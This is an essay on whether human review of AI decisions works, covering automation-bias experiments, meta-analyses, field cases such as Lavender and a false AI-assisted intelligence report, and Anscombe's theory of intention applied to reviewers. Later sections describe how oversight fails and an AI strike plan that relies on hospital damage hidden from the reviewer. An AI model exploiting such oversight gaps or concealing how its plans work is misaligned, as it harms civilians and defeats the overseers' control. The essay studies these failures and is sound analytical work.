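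The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations to get steadily worse. They were right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone badly wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to listen and answer first, and could revise their answer once they saw the recommendation. This second procedure, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is a popular remedy for automation bias because it should stop people from using the machine's answer as their starting point.

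Participants' average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten to 58 per cent in the last. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it. In the last block, participants who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's got 52 per cent right, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

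This is awkward for defenders of review, because the people who judged first did what the third premise asks. They listened to the recording and gave their own answers, which were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Then they saw the AI's recommendations and changed enough correct answers to wrong ones to end up less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent made participants doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers did fall sooner than their trust in the system. A reviewer therefore has to be willing to keep a judgement when the AI disagrees, and an approval log would not show whether that happened.

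Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The first is that the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone. Participants missed this standard in the first block, where they scored 81 per cent but would have scored 90 by accepting every recommendation. The second is that the person must not do worse with the AI than without it. Participants missed this standard in the other three blocks, where they would have done better to ignore the AI. They still overruled many bad recommendations. In the last block, anyone who followed the AI every time would have scored zero.

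The experiment randomised who judged first, so the procedure rather than the kind of doctor probably explains the difference between the groups. It is less informative about what would happen in a hospital. Reliability always fell quickly and in the same order, whereas a real fault might come and go. The last block combined a useless AI with mismatched displays, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The participants also had only a recording and a few details about the patient. A doctor at the bedside could notice breathlessness, but would also be more tired and hurried.

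### When a reviewer improves the result

Many studies of people working with AI compare them with people working without it, which shows whether the AI helps them. Anyone defending human review needs a comparison with the AI working alone, which would show whether adding a reviewer improves the results.

The largest recent meta-analysis makes both comparisons. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

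An earlier analysis by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is closer to a reviewer's situation. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. The combination again did worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this loss disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That might have meant the problem was fading, but the 2026 analysis found a loss again in almost entirely different studies.

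The average combines two opposite effects. In the 2024 analysis, when the AI alone did better than people alone, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's. When people did better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. So a reviewer tends to help when they are a better judge than the AI, which will be true of fewer tasks as the software improves.

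The 2024 analysis describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that produced both outcomes with the same set-up. Participants saw a case and the AI's prediction, and some also saw a description of the AI's accuracy on that type of case. In classifying images of birds, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 81 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached only 55 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent.

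Review clearly helped in the bird task. People who ignored the AI would have scored 81, so the other nine points came from following it in the right places. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own opinion. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the benefit office rather well. An official who knows the local employers may easily see that two people with the same name have been confused. The same official may be no better than anybody else at guessing which claimants have undeclared savings, and would do more good by checking identities and leaving the guesses alone. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies also differed in other ways.

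The EU's rule that two people must confirm a remote identification has this problem. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* discusses earlier experiments in which people compared faces with an AI's help. The aided people did not surpass the AI's own accuracy in any of them. The rule can still be useful, because overall accuracy counts missed and false matches equally, while the rule exists only to prevent false ones. Two people who can reject matches but not add any might wrongly let some suspects go and still protect innocent people from arrest.

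Training might also help if reviewers found out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. Where people received both the AI's explanations and the correct answers, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone, by 0.30 standard deviations, although the data are also compatible with no gain. Where people received only the explanations, the combination did worse than the better of the two, by 0.31 standard deviations. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*,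 found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

Officials in a benefit office can easily go without such feedback. If an official wrongly stops a payment, the claimant may appeal to a different team months later, or give up. Either way, the official never learns of the mistake and keeps working with explanations but no correct answers, the combination that did worst in the reanalysis.

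An improvement in average accuracy can still leave some patients worse off. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a language model helped doctors classify deposits in the arteries of the neck. Among junior doctors, the most common error fell from 88 cases to 21, but 33 of their 800 readings were correct without the AI and wrong with it. On these figures, a hospital would be right to prefer the aided doctors, but it could not use the average to assure a patient behind one of those 33 readings that a doctor's own judgement had protected them.

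Vaccaro and colleagues found that results varied enormously between experiments, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to any one office or command post. Averages are also of little use for judging rare disasters, and most experiments give every mistake the same weight. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy on routine cases might be worth having for a single decision like Petrov's, but an experiment with 40 trials cannot measure that benefit.

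### Twenty seconds and one in a hundred

Records from systems in use are messier than experiments, but they come from people doing the job under real pressure. The best-known figures are from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on a system called Lavender in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had checked a sample by hand and knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Reviewers nevertheless often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

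The army disputed this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to the army, such systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own rules.

These accounts conflict, but reviewers could take 20 seconds even under a rule that requires independent examination. If the six officers interviewed told the truth, some people worked this way, but the interviews cannot establish how many. Logs that might show this are not public.

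If the officers were right, the short check would have caught one kind of mistake, a woman on the list, because the armed groups' fighters are men. It would have missed a man who had the same name as a militant or a militant's old telephone. Twenty seconds can be enough to check whether a target is male, but that does not establish whether he is a combatant. The second premise would already have failed, since the reviewer would not have known enough to judge, however attentive they were.

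Civilian agencies sometimes publish how often staff overrule the software. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas (2019), writing for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Clerks lacked time, feared how their supervisors would react, and believed that the process was objective. Poland's government decided to abandon the system after the country's constitutional court ruled against it.

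A low override rate, like a high approval rate, is ambiguous on its own but much more informative alongside the error rate. Suppose software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers overrule it in 1 per cent. Then at least 9 per cent of decisions go through with an error, even if every override was correct. By the same arithmetic, the Polish clerks could have caught every mistake only if the algorithm put fewer than one person in a hundred into the wrong group. An error rate that low would be remarkable for a questionnaire about something as complicated as a person's chances of finding work.

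A high override rate would not settle the matter either, since reviewers might be overruling the software in the wrong cases. A better test is whether they overrule it more often when it is wrong. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to check this. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline see a software risk score when they decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and the fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

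This is among the best evidence for the defenders because the errors were real rather than staged for an experiment. Unlike the doctors with headphones, the hotline staff also had other information about the case, including what the caller had just told them. But the evidence comes from only one office and concerns one kind of fault. Most agencies would need to recheck a random sample of decisions to produce similar evidence. Successful appeals, such as those at issue in the American lawsuit over the insurance algorithm nH Predict, are a poor substitute because many people with a good case never appeal.

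### A false report about a Chinese ship

Reviewers can also fail because each assumes somebody else has checked. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military this spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

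Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises how CNN's sources explained the mistake. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and identified the cargo wrongly. The analyst had AI write this up in the usual format for such reports, and the officials who received the report treated it like any other. Four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air.

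Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that a chatbot had helped produce it, and called the operation off. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war", though CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the underlying intelligence. The officials who received the report were less able to check it, because they had no sign that a machine had identified the cargo. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable. The format normally indicates that an analyst has weighed the evidence, but here AI had supplied both the format and the finding. An official who trusted the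 report was relying on a colleague's judgement that may never have taken place. More readers of the same document would not have helped much, since they would all have relied on it in the same way.

Several of CNN's sources blamed working conditions. *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian account of the story, reports that AI had put pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and that younger analysts especially tended to trust the tools without questioning them enough. Another source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

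Defenders of review can fairly reply that a person did catch the error, and that without the late check, armed Americans might have boarded a Chinese ship. The case supports their view that checks are valuable when people go back to the underlying evidence. It also supports the critics, since everyone who handled the report earlier had let it through. Nobody can calculate from this case how often such checks succeed. The story rests on anonymous sources, and journalists are more likely to hear about a near-disaster than about a false report that an analyst deleted or that nobody discovered.

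### If the checking were perfect

Poor checking weakens the claim that review makes someone accountable. A tribunal can summon an official who approved a proposal in a few seconds, but that official has no reasons of their own to give. The tribunal would learn more from the manager who set the daily number of cases, or from whoever decided that one line of explanation was enough.

Better conditions could fix much of this. Suppose the department gives the official the whole file, enough time, and the results of every appeal, and the official catches every mistake. The wages are the claimant's, they are above the limit, and the official can explain the calculation. The department may have started the programme to recover money from fraudsters, or to cut spending by a fixed amount before an election, and chosen the claimants least likely to appeal. The official would check the same payslip against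 the same limit in either case, and could explain that check correctly without knowing why the department started the programme.

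## What it is to intend a specific action

That official can say why the payment stopped, but can only guess why the department went looking at this claimant.

In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) proposed that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which the answer gives the person's reason for acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, separates this sense from two others. If someone announces that the cafeteria is serving french fries, a listener who asks "Why?" wants evidence, such as a sign the speaker saw. If the lights go out, someone who asks "Why?" wants a cause, such as a blown fuse. But if a man suddenly walks out of a lecture, someone who asks "Why?" wants his reason for leaving, which might be that he needed more coffee.

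People can reject the question "Why?" by saying that they didn't know they were doing the thing, or that it was involuntary, as when a face at the window makes someone jump and knock a cup off the table. "For no particular reason" does answer the question, because a person can do something on purpose without any further aim. Anscombe doesn't treat "I was not aware I was doing that" as proof, since the speaker may be lying.

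### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's best-known example, which the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints, a man pumps water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody will notice until it is too late to cure them. The leaders of a state that is exterminating the Jews live in the house with their families. The poisoner expects better people to take power once the leaders are dead, and has told the pumper so.

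This man is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning a household. He is also tensing certain muscles, casting an odd shadow on a rockery and making the pump click in a rhythm. Anscombe counts all of this as one action with many descriptions. "Why?" applies to some of the descriptions and not to others, so philosophers say that an action is intentional *under a description*. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father.

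What the pumper intends depends on what he knows and what he wants. Suppose he knows about the poison and wants the leaders dead. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he says he is working the pump. He is working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the household. Each answer describes the same action more broadly and gives his intention in doing what the previous answer described. If the questions continue, he eventually answers with what he hopes will follow, such as a better government, rather than what he is doing now.

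Now suppose he knows nothing about the poison. He can explain why he is filling the tank, but if someone asks why he is poisoning those people, he will say he didn't know he was. He fills the tank intentionally but poisons the household unintentionally, although his movements and the deaths are the same as if he had known. The poisoner intended the deaths but never touched the pump. So the question of who did this on purpose has two correct answers, depending on whether "this" means filling the tank or poisoning the household.

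The difficult case is the man who knows about the poison but only wants his wage. He says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." Anscombe holds that this is not the kind of answer that makes an action intentional. By her test, he fills the tank intentionally and knows he is filling it with poison, but does not intentionally poison anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) instead describes him as poisoning the household intentionally, even though he neither intended nor wanted the harm.

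This disagreement is partly about the word "intentionally", which in ordinary speech often means little more than "knowingly". On both accounts, the deaths were not part of the man's aim. That does not make him innocent, because he knew what was in the water and kept pumping.

He also can't make his story true just by telling it. As Speaks explains, Anscombe rejects the idea that an intention is a conscious inner event, such as saying certain words to oneself, because a person could say the same words as a joke. But she offers a condition that can serve as a check. Someone who claims to be doing one thing in order to bring about another must drop the claim once they accept that the first won't lead to the second. If the would-be killer learns that someone has replaced the poison with harmless dye, he can no longer say that he is pumping to kill the leaders. The wage earner can hear the same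 news and carry on, but he would stop if he learned that nobody was going to pay him.

### Knowing without looking

Anscombe also thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe it. Someone filling a kettle doesn't have to watch their hands to find out what they are doing. She illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man has picked up margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote. An intention is like the shopper's list, because the action is supposed to match it. An approval log, like the detective's list, only records what happened.

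Speaks tests Anscombe's claim about knowledge against counterexamples. Someone pressing hard to make ten carbon copies at once can't tell until afterwards whether all ten came out. If they did, the person made ten copies intentionally without knowing it at the time. Speaks takes from the philosopher Kieran Setiya a weaker claim that still holds in this case, which is that anyone who acts intentionally is doing *something* they believe they are doing, such as pressing hard on the paper.

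Self-deception is a more serious problem, and Speaks sees no way to avoid it. People can have false beliefs about why they do things, so even a sincere explanation may be wrong. A tribunal that asks an official for reasons has to compare the reply with how the official behaved in other cases.

Tools can also leave gaps in what people know about their own work. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney imagine someone who sketches a robot and has an AI program draw the arm. If asked about the shading on the arm, this person may only be able to say that the program did it that way.

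How much someone needs to know depends on the act. Bierson and Schwenkler, in *What Is the Bearing of Thinking on Doing?*, describe a witness who sees someone take letters from a neighbour's mailbox. The person could be stealing the letters or collecting them as a favour to a neighbour on holiday, and the movements might look exactly the same. A traveller who picks up the wrong suitcase, thinking it is her own, has not stolen it. To steal it, she would have to know that it belonged to someone else, though not that the law calls this theft. Making a contract requires more knowledge, because people who sign without understanding that they are committing themselves have not really agreed to anything, even if others may in practice hold them to it.

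### The reason that moved the person

A person can have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Suppose the pumper knows about the poison, needs his wage and has a brother in one of the regime's camps. He has two reasons to pump, and either would explain what he does. A complete list of his reasons would not show which one he acted on.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson addressed this problem in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He explained an action by its "primary reason", a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind together with the belief that this action is of that kind. The pumper wants to earn money and believes that pumping will earn it. For Davidson, the pumper acted for this reason only if it caused him to pump. If his need for money led him to pump and his hatred of the regime made no difference, he pumped for the money.

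Causation alone is not enough, as Davidson himself recognised. In one example, a conspirator plans to signal to an accomplice by shaking, and the plan makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention has caused the movement he intended, but he did not shake intentionally. Defenders of the causal view reply that a reason must cause an action in the right way, but they disagree about what the right way is. Anscombe denied that the relation between an intention and an action was causal.

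The reason someone acted on may differ from a reason they could cite. Employment tribunals regularly deal with this difference. An employer who dismisses a pregnant worker may point to her poor attendance, and the records may be accurate. The tribunal still has to decide whether her attendance or her pregnancy led the employer to dismiss her.

Davidson's early theory had trouble with intentions that nobody has begun to carry out. Someone may intend to write a book review without having opened the book, so there is no action yet for a reason to explain. Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, made such cases central in 1987. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman treats intentions as plans, which are usually incomplete and which people tend to keep without reconsidering them. Suppose a couple decide in January to visit a sister in Lisbon at Easter. Unlike a couple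 who only wish to see Lisbon, they must work out how to get there, and they turn down other invitations for that week and don't reconsider the trip every morning.

Plans let people decide in advance for moments when they will have no time to think, and let others rely on what they will do. But someone reluctant to reconsider a plan may ignore new moral reasons against it.

Bratman's account also suggests where an investigator might look for evidence. A pumper who intends to kill the household will want to know whether they drink from the tank, and will try something else if they switch to bottled water. The wage earner has no reason to do either. His intention to earn money will show in other choices, such as arriving on time.

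### Two bombers

Philosophers often use two wartime cases to separate what people intend from what they only foresee. A terror bomber attacks a town to kill civilians and break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. If the civilians leave before the raid, the terror bomber's plan fails, but the tactical bomber's plan works just as well.

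The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains the principle behind this contrast. It may sometimes be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Philosophers trace the principle to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence.

Foreseeing a harm without intending it does not in itself excuse the person who causes it. The good must be large enough to justify the harm, and the person must look for less harmful ways to achieve it. A doctor can't treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and call the death a side effect. Anscombe also accepted the distinction. She wrote in her pamphlet "Mr Truman's Degree" that a careful attack on munitions factories is not murder, even if it is certain to kill innocent people, but that unscrupulousness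 about the possibilities makes it murder. *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions* (Dumitrescu, 2019) disputes her view that the bomber of such a factory merely foresees the civilian deaths.

To permit something is to let it happen when one could have stopped it. *What have I done?* contrasts authorities who refuse to pay a ransom with the terrorist who kills the hostages because it isn't paid. The terrorist did the killing, even though the authorities may have foreseen the deaths.

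A person can permit a harm and also intend it. A lifeguard might let a swimmer drown because she is busy saving two children, or because the swimmer is a rival she wants dead. She permits the death in both cases but intends it only in the second. A person's job also affects what others count as something that person did. Bierson and Schwenkler point out that if a ship's pilot and a passenger are both asleep when the ship hits an iceberg, only the pilot has sunk it.

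The main objection is that people can redraw the line between means and side effects whenever it suits them. The terror bomber could say that he only needs the enemy to *believe* the civilians are dead until the war is over, and that he would be delighted if they then turned out to be alive. On this description, their deaths are a side effect. Philippa Foot imagined explorers trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in the only way out. They blow him up with dynamite, and say they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the general pattern, in which what looked like an intended harm turns out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen harm. If this move works, anyone can make a harm count as unintended by describing their aim more narrowly.

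One reply is that people can choose how to describe their plan, but not what it needs to work. Warren Quinn proposed asking whether someone deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and whether the victims are harmed through that involvement. The terror bomber meets both conditions even on his own far-fetched description, since his plan requires bombs to fall on civilians. The tactical bomber doesn't, because his plan would work with no civilians there.

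A problem for this reply is that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades also deliberately involves himself in the explosion, and most people admire him for it. Quinn can accept this, because he thinks that harming people in this direct way needs a stronger justification but is not always wrong. However, his test distinguishes using people from harming them incidentally, which is not quite the same as distinguishing intending a death from foreseeing it.

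Judgments of intention also depend on the observer. Research by the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. Suppose one person diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a workman, in order to save five others, and another does so to spare a rare wildflower. The workman's death plays the same part in both plans. Neither person meant to kill him, because neither plan needs him to be on the track. But observers, including an angry tribunal, might mistake the second person's terrible priorities for an intention to kill.

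### How the law grades states of mind

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, distinguishes four levels of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The examples below adapt a case from Bierson and Schwenkler, in which several children at a summer camp have deadly peanut allergies and a counsellor's peanut butter sandwich kills one of them.

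| State of mind | Test | At the camp |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Did the person aim at the result? | A counsellor serves the sandwich in order to kill the child |
| Knowledge | Was the person practically certain of the result? | The counsellor is sure the sandwich will kill the child, but can't be bothered to make another lunch |
| Recklessness | Did the person consciously disregard a serious, unjustified risk? | The counsellor knows that some children have dangerous allergies and doesn't check which |
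| Negligence | Should the person have noticed such a risk? | The counsellor skipped the safety meeting because it sounded boring, and never thinks about allergies |

If the parents had told the counsellor that the child had no allergies, the counsellor would not be in any of these states. Bierson and Schwenkler stress that ignorance excuses only people who are not to blame for it. The counsellor ought to have gone to the meeting. Likewise, a general can't escape blame for killing civilians by deliberately not finding out who is in the target area.

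Under the Code, the pumper who wants the leaders dead acts with purpose, and the wage earner acts with knowledge. The man who knows nothing about the poison is at most negligent, if he should have noticed that something was wrong. The Code treats both purposeful and knowing killings as murder, so the case that divides philosophers is fairly easy for a court. English law reaches a similar result by letting a jury find that a defendant intended a death if they knew it was virtually certain. A court can therefore find "intent" when someone knew what would happen, even if they didn't want it.

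Courts also tend to stop asking "why?" sooner than Anscombe would. A son who gives his dying father an overdose out of pity and a nephew who gives his uncle one for the inheritance both kill on purpose. Their motives may affect the sentence, but usually not whether the killing was murder.

### Who intended this, and why?

A full answer to the question of who intended an action includes a person, a description of the act, and the person's reason for doing it under that description. An answer that leaves one of these out can be true and still miss the point. For example, "The pumper filled the tank because it was his job" is a complete answer about the water supply, but it doesn't identify who wanted the household dead.

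Anscombe's book grew out of a dispute over which description of an action mattered. *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, by Wiseman, recounts that in 1956 Oxford proposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anscombe opposed it because she held that Truman was guilty of mass murder. The head of one Oxford society replied that nobody could blame Truman merely because "his signature is at the foot of the order".

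The following year, the philosopher Patrick Nowell-Smith put the difficulty more carefully. He asked whether Truman's act was signing an order, killing a number of Japanese people, or saving a number of lives. If it was only the signing, there was nothing to condemn, but if it also included the consequences, why count the killing and not the saving?

Anscombe denied that Truman had saved lives, since she believed he knew that the Japanese were trying to negotiate a surrender. But her account provides an answer to Nowell-Smith even if Truman did save lives. Signing, killing and saving could all describe one act, and asking "why?" repeatedly would put these descriptions in order. As she saw it, Truman signed so that the bombs would fall, and the bombs were to kill people in the two cities so that Japan would surrender. He saved any lives by means of the killing, so nobody could praise him for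 saving them without accepting that he intended to kill. A defender could reply that the deaths were a side effect of attacking military targets. The dispute would then be about Truman's plan, and records of how he and his advisers chose the cities would be evidence for one side or the other.

Truman's signature could not settle what he intended. It identified him and supported one description of what he did, that he had signed the order, which nobody at Oxford disputed. His defender mentioned the signature to make him seem less responsible, whereas organisations that name a reviewer usually want to show that somebody was responsible.

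## Whether a reviewer who approves an action also intends it

A reviewer's name in an approval log, like Truman's signature, does not settle what that person intended. In *Why having "humans in the loop" in an AI war is an illusion*, an MIT Technology Review essay, the cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) argues that this makes human review a poor safeguard for military AI.

### The hospital near the munitions store

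In Maoz's example, an AI system plans a strike on an enemy munitions store and reports a 92 per cent chance of success. A reviewer sees a legitimate military target and high odds, and approves the strike. She doesn't know that the plan depends on damaging a nearby children's hospital.

The damage might help if, for example, fire crews went to the hospital first and left the munitions to burn. The damage would then be part of how the plan works, as civilian deaths are part of how the terror bomber's plan works. The system would have reported a lower chance of success if the hospital had been ten miles away.

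Maoz uses the term "intention gap" for the difference between what an AI system calculates and what a human overseer can understand before the weapon fires. He considers the debate about humans in the loop a distraction from this gap, and calls for more research into what happens inside AI systems. In Anscombe's terms, his argument has four premises:

1. A person intends an action only under descriptions that they know apply to it.
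2. An AI system's plan can depend on something the reviewer doesn't know.
3. The thing she doesn't know can be what makes the plan objectionable.
4. Approving the plan doesn't tell her anything new about it.

So her approval does not show that she intended the strike under the description people will ask about afterwards. The argument is strong because it holds even when the review meets nearly every condition its defenders want. The reviewer can be alert, well trained and free to refuse, with hours to decide, and she will still approve a plan she has misunderstood.

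The fact that the reviewer intended to carry out a plan that included the damage doesn't necessarily mean she intended the damage. Oedipus, for example, didn't intend to kill his father, even though he intended to kill a man who was his father.

The assumption that the reviewer has to be ignorant is easier to question. If the designers knew about the hospital's role and left it off the screen, they could add it, and the example would only be an objection to a bad display. The criticism is more serious if the system learned from data that such damage helps and nobody knows there is anything to add. This is why Maoz wants research into the systems themselves.

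Even a good estimate of civilian damage might not be enough. Suppose the screen shows the hospital and warns that the blast will probably damage it. The reviewer would naturally take this for a side effect and weigh it against the value of destroying the store, without knowing that the damage accounts for part of the plan's 92 per cent.

The same thing could happen in the benefit office. Suppose the department asks for software that finds payments it can stop "successfully", and counts a stop as successful if the payment stays stopped. The software might learn to pick claimants who are too ill to appeal. An official could check each claimant's income correctly and approve every proposal without knowing that the software had picked claimants partly because they were ill.

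### Four versions of the approval

What the reviewer intends depends on what she knows, so it helps to change the example one detail at a time.

| Version | What she intends | What she knows about the hospital | What she risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows that the plan counts on the damage | To destroy the store, and perhaps to use the hospital to do it | That the damage is expected, and how it helps | Harm she has been warned about |
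| The screen doesn't show it | To destroy the store | Nothing | Nothing she had reason to suspect |
| She could have asked and did not | To destroy the store | Nothing for certain | That the plan contains something she would have refused |
| She watches and does not veto | Her silence doesn't reveal it | Whatever she noticed | Whatever she noticed and ignored |

In the first version, the reviewer might still say that she only wanted to destroy the store and would have been delighted if the hospital had survived. One test is to imagine a message telling her that the hospital now has a blast wall and the chance of success has fallen to 60 per cent. If she calls off the strike because it wasn't worth attempting without the damage, she was relying on the damage. If she goes ahead anyway, the damage looks more like something she was prepared to put up with. She is still to blame, much as the man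 at the pump is when he knows about the poison and only wants his wage. Under the Model Penal Code, her state of mind might count as knowledge or recklessness, depending on how sure she was of the damage.

The reviewer who isn't shown the hospital's role resembles the man who knows nothing about the poison. She knows how likely the plan is to work but not how it works. That doesn't make her intention defective, since people often settle on an end and leave the means to somebody else. Even if she thought "whatever it takes", which would be a bad attitude for someone who approves air strikes, she still wouldn't have intended to damage a hospital.

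If she could have asked a question, the useful one would have been how likely the strike was to succeed without damaging the hospital. Her reason for not asking affects how much she is to blame. She was reckless if she saw the hospital on the map, wondered about it and moved on. If the hospital never crossed her mind, she was at most negligent, and only if a careful reviewer would have thought of it. She is more to blame if she suspected the answer and avoided asking so she could later say she hadn't known. Even then, she may not have wanted the damage, though few people would consider that much of a defence.

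In the last version, she is on the loop, and the strike goes ahead at noon unless she stops it. If she knows about the hospital and wants it damaged, she is like the lifeguard who lets a rival drown. But she might instead have been watching another screen. The log would contain no veto in either case, so the absence of a veto is even weaker evidence of her intention than a click, which at least shows that she responded to this particular plan.

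### Setting the reasons, taking them over or letting it happen

There are at least three views of what a person does by approving a machine's proposal. On the first, she is the author of the action and sets the reasons for it. On the second, she adopts the action, taking over reasons that came from elsewhere because she understands and accepts them. On the third, she only permits the action.

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, argues for the most demanding view, authorship. His main example is a firm that buys an AI system to rank job applicants. The system has learned from the firm's old hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". A recruiter reviews each ranking and can overrule it, and the firm can name her afterwards. But nobody decided that the system's definition of a high performer was the right one for this job. In Walton's terms, the recruiter has control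 but did not author the decision.

For Walton, authorship means exercising judgement that someone can answer for at five points:

- what the system is for;
- what counts as a good output;
- how people check its outputs;
- whether to act on this one;
- whether to stand behind the final result.

A physician who uses AI to draft a clinical note can meet all five. The note is for the patient's care, and the medical profession has set the standards for it. She checks the draft against what happened during the visit, corrects it, signs it and takes responsibility for it.

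Like the recruiter, the physician did not invent the standards she applies. But Walton argues that the physician's profession deliberately set and revised those standards, and that she adopted them when she joined it. The firm only bought a product with a definition of merit built into it.

Walton also thinks someone must have actually faced the choice of definition and made it. It isn't enough that the recruiter *could* defend the definition if asked, and he takes a readiness to defend a standard one never set as a sign of having inherited it. Zeiser, by contrast, holds that people own a decision if it reflects value judgements they can explain and answer for, and would therefore make sure they can endorse the values in the system.

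This account is too demanding as a test of intention, though it is plausible as an account of what organisations owe to the people they judge. Suppose the man at the pump hears the poisoner's plan, agrees with it and starts pumping. He certainly intends to kill the household, even though he has authored very little, since the poisoner chose the victims, the method and the political aim. Walton is writing about answerability rather than intention, and authorship does matter there. In the hiring example, it would be pointless to ask the recruiter why the firm prefers such applicants if she had no part in choosing that goal.

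A reviewer who adopts an action comes closer to intending it than one who only approves it. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) writes that an academic peer reviewer may submit a criticism that an AI model wrote, as long as she has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it. The problem arises when she submits an objection that she can't evaluate or explain. Ye proposes checkpoints for important decisions, at which a person must be able to say that they understand the judgement, endorse it and take responsibility for its consequences.

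Records of AI use aren't enough to tell whether this has happened. In 2026, the organisers of the machine learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to identify reviewers who had apparently broken a ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye points out that someone who detects a model's involvement still learns little about whether the reviewer could have defended the review. How much of an opinion a person wrote themselves doesn't determine how well they understand it.

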